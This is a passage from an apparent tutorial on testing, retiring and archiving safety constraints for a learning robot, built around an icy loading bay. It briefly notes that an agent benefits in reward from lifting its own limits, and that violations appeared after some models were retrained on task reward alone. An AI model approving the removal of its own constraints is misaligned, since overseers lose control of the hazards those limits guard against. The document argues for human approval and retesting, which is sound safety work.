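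The next tests cover ambiguous contexts. Benjamins and colleagues proposed adding noise to the context information, since real sensors measure it imperfectly. Suppose the floor is at −0.5 °C and the ice limit applies whenever the thermometer reads below 2 °C. If the reading has a standard deviation of 1 °C, it will be too high to trigger the limit about 0.6% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, this happens about 11% of the time. The tester can increase the noise until the robot misses too many icy floors, then choose a sensor with much less noise than that. The tester should also make the sources conflict, for example by setting the manager's label to "dry" while the thermometer reads −1 °C. The robot passes if it keeps the limit or runs a safe braking test.

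Testing an agent in one unfamiliar context isn't enough. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft under gravity close to that of Mars, then tested it on other planets. Of the planets it hadn't trained on, it crashed least on Pluto, where gravity is weak, and more often where gravity was strong. On Pluto it probably also wasted fuel preparing for a harder landing, as a robot loses time to a needless constraint. A tester who tried only Pluto would have overestimated the agent's safety. For the loading bay, the tests should include a surface more slippery than any in training, such as oil, and a harmless novelty, such as rubber matting.

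### Five measures

Suppose a test consists of 40 crossings on ice, 60 on a dry floor and 40 more on ice. After the ice melts, the robot keeps driving slowly for six crossings. When the ice returns, the robot drives fast for three crossings and skids once.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed constraints | Share of crossings on the returned ice without the limit | 3 of 40, or 7.5% |
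| Needless constraints | Share of dry crossings with the winter limit | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Delay in recognising a change | Crossings before the robot applies the right limit | 6 after the thaw, 3 after the freeze |
| Harm on return | Damage before the limit is back in force | One skid, or 30 minutes |
| Task performance | Average crossing time on each floor | 6.5 seconds when dry, against an ideal of 5 |

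The tester should record which context the robot inferred, because a robot that detects ice and speeds anyway has a different fault from one that fails to detect the ice.

Average reward can almost completely hide missed constraints. With a wrong context, the climbing robot failed more than six times as often, but its average reward fell by only 7.5%, from 21.97 to 20.32. This reward left out the term for how a trial ended. The policy without context failed less often than the one with a wrong context but had a lower reward (17.48), so ranking the two by this reward would have favored the more dangerous one.

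The delivery robot's average reward can rise when it fails to detect ice, because fast crossings save time. Suppose it makes 30,000 crossings a year, 5,000 of them on ice, and fails to detect the ice on 100. That is 2% of the crossings where the limit matters, but only 0.3% of all crossings. Benjamins and colleagues faced a similar problem and raised the penalty for a crash from 100 to 10,000 points during testing, so that crashes stood out from clumsy landings. Counting crashes separately is simpler and doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

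Averaging cost over several visits to the same context can also hide whether an agent has kept a constraint. Coursey and colleagues divide an agent's total cost in a task by the number of visits. By that measure, a robot that skids ten times in its first winter and never in its second scores the same as one that skids five times in each, although only the first robot has kept its constraint.

A robot can also have a low cost because it does its task poorly, like the robot arm that seldom reached the button. Coursey and colleagues also tested a method that replays old experience during training. On the two-legged running robot, this method had a cost of only 667, but it earned about a quarter of the reward of EWC without a safety term. The robot seldom broke the speed limit because it had hardly learned to run. Each safety measurement therefore needs to be reported with task performance.

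### How many trials are enough

If the true rate of missed constraints is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the robot misses fewer than 2% of returns, the tester needs about 150 returns without a miss. The tester needs 236 trials if one miss occurs and 313 if two occur. The tester should fix the number of trials and the number of misses allowed in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the 95% figure.

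A trial means a separate return of the ice. A hundred crossings on one icy morning test the robot's recognition roughly once, because the same thermometer error would affect them all. Suppose the tester does ten runs in each of 15 cold spells, and the results within a spell have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction then reduces the 150 runs to about 27 independent trials, which raises the upper limit from 2% to about 11%.

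A real bay would take many winters to provide 150 independent returns, so most trials have to use frozen patches, recorded sensor data or a simulator. The trials should concentrate on temperatures near freezing, where mistakes are most likely. A clean result in a simulator depends on how well the simulator reproduces faulty sensors.

Even a 2% rate may be too high, since it allows almost one missed day in a winter with 45 icy days. If people work in the bay and the operator accepts a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, the test would require 30,000 clean returns. In that case, a separate speed governor is better than more testing.

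### When to retire a constraint

The earlier decision to keep or delete a constraint concerns a hazard that is absent today. Retiring the constraint requires evidence that the hazard can't come back. A winter without incidents isn't enough by itself, but a known physical change can be, if the operator tests it in the worst conditions recorded in the old logs.

To test whether floor heating has removed the hazard, for example, the operator should wet the floor on one of the coldest nights, leave the heating on and measure friction where the robot used to skid. The operator should then consider what happens if the heating fails. If a power cut could bring back the ice, the heating has only made the hazard rarer, and the limit should stay with a narrower condition, such as "heating off and floor below 2 °C". Fully retiring the limit makes sense if the bay closes automatically whenever the heating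 fails.

Before retiring the limit, the operator can suspend it for one cold season. During that season the robot doesn't slow down, but it records each time the old condition would have applied, and staff then check the floor. This is suitable only where a mistake would do no worse than dent a rack. If a mistake could injure someone, the limit should stay in force during the checks.

The agent may propose retiring a constraint but shouldn't approve it, since lifting limits usually raises its reward. The person responsible for preventing the harm, such as the site safety engineer, should approve it, not a manager whom the company judges only by delivery times. If the hazard could injure people, it makes sense to also require a signature from someone who represents the staff in the bay. If the constraint depends on a permission, only the person or organisation that can grant that permission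 should be able to retire the constraint.

### Keeping an archived copy

Retired constraints belong in an archive, because even a careful retirement may be a mistake. Suppose the operator is 98% sure that the ice has gone for good. In the earlier example, relearning the limit takes 300 minutes, an active limit uses up 13 minutes a year, and the robot recognises ice nine times out of ten. Keeping the limit active would save an expected 5.4 minutes ($0.02\times0.9\times300$), which is less than the 13 it would use up. If staff would restore an archived copy in time on half the occasions when ice returned, the copy would save 3 minutes a year and take almost no time to keep.

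The archive should hold the limit, its condition, the original evidence, the version of the ice detector, the reason for retirement and the events that should reopen the case, such as removal of the heating. It should be separate from the rules the agent reads while working. Run and Ding warn that an old rule in plain language can still sound fluent and authoritative after it has become wrong. One of their tests compares an agent that sees such a rule unmarked with one that sees it marked as retired.

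### Merging duplicate contexts

Libraries also collect duplicates. Suppose one engineer stored a limit for "ice" and another stored one for "frost". Last winter the ice limit applied on 48 days, the frost limit on 45, and both on 43. At least one applied on 50 days, so they overlapped on 86% of them. If both protect against skidding and the robot can't reliably tell the two conditions apart, the operator can merge them. The merged entry should apply whenever either condition holds, which covers all 50 days. It should use the stricter limit until tests support a higher one. The originals go into the archive.

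Overlap alone doesn't justify merging two constraints. Ice and people unloading by hand may both require a 0.5 m/s limit on the same mornings, but for different reasons. If the operator merged those entries and later retired the merged entry because the floor heating prevents ice, the people unloading would lose their protection.

### Signs that the system is failing

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
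| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries overlap more each year | Duplicates, or contexts too similar to tell apart | Compare their hazards and try a merger |
| A constraint never applies | The hazard has gone, the sensor is broken or the condition can't be met | Chill the thermometer and see whether the limit switches on |
| A constraint always applies | The condition is too broad, or the sensor has stuck | Repeat the paired test on a dry floor |
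| New contexts keep appearing | The detector treats noise as change | Replay old records through it |
| Staff often override a limit | The limit is needless, or people are taking risks | Examine the floor after each override |

Recognizing the right context tends to get harder as the number of contexts grows. Fu and colleagues' system predicted the right context much less often with 50 tasks than with 10. It hadn't become worse relative to chance, because the chance of a correct guess also fell, from 10% to 2%. But a robot choosing a speed limit needs the right answer, so its accuracy matters more than how far it beats chance.

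The operator can also track the detector's errors with a numerical score. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this for an agent that follows a learned description of a task's stages and is unsure which stage it has reached. When an episode ends, the agent finds out whether its belief was right and calculates its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. It relearns the description when the average error since the last revision passes a threshold.

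In the loading bay, a braking test at the end of each morning could show whether the floor was icy. When the robot has given ice a 1.3% chance, its error is 4.34 if the floor was icy and 0.013 if it was dry. If it gives that estimate every morning, one icy morning in 20 produces an average error of 0.23, and one in 40 produces 0.12. A threshold of 0.2 would raise an alarm only in the first case. For a safety constraint, the alarm should alert a person rather than trigger automatic relearning, which could overwrite the limit.

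The system needs to be tested again after every round of training, even if the previous version passed. On nine of Shen's tasks, the original model showed no violations, but some appeared after it trained on the task reward alone. The original model's clean result came from only 36 attempts, so it is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 8%. A robot that passed 150 trials in November and then trained all summer has to pass them again before the next frost.
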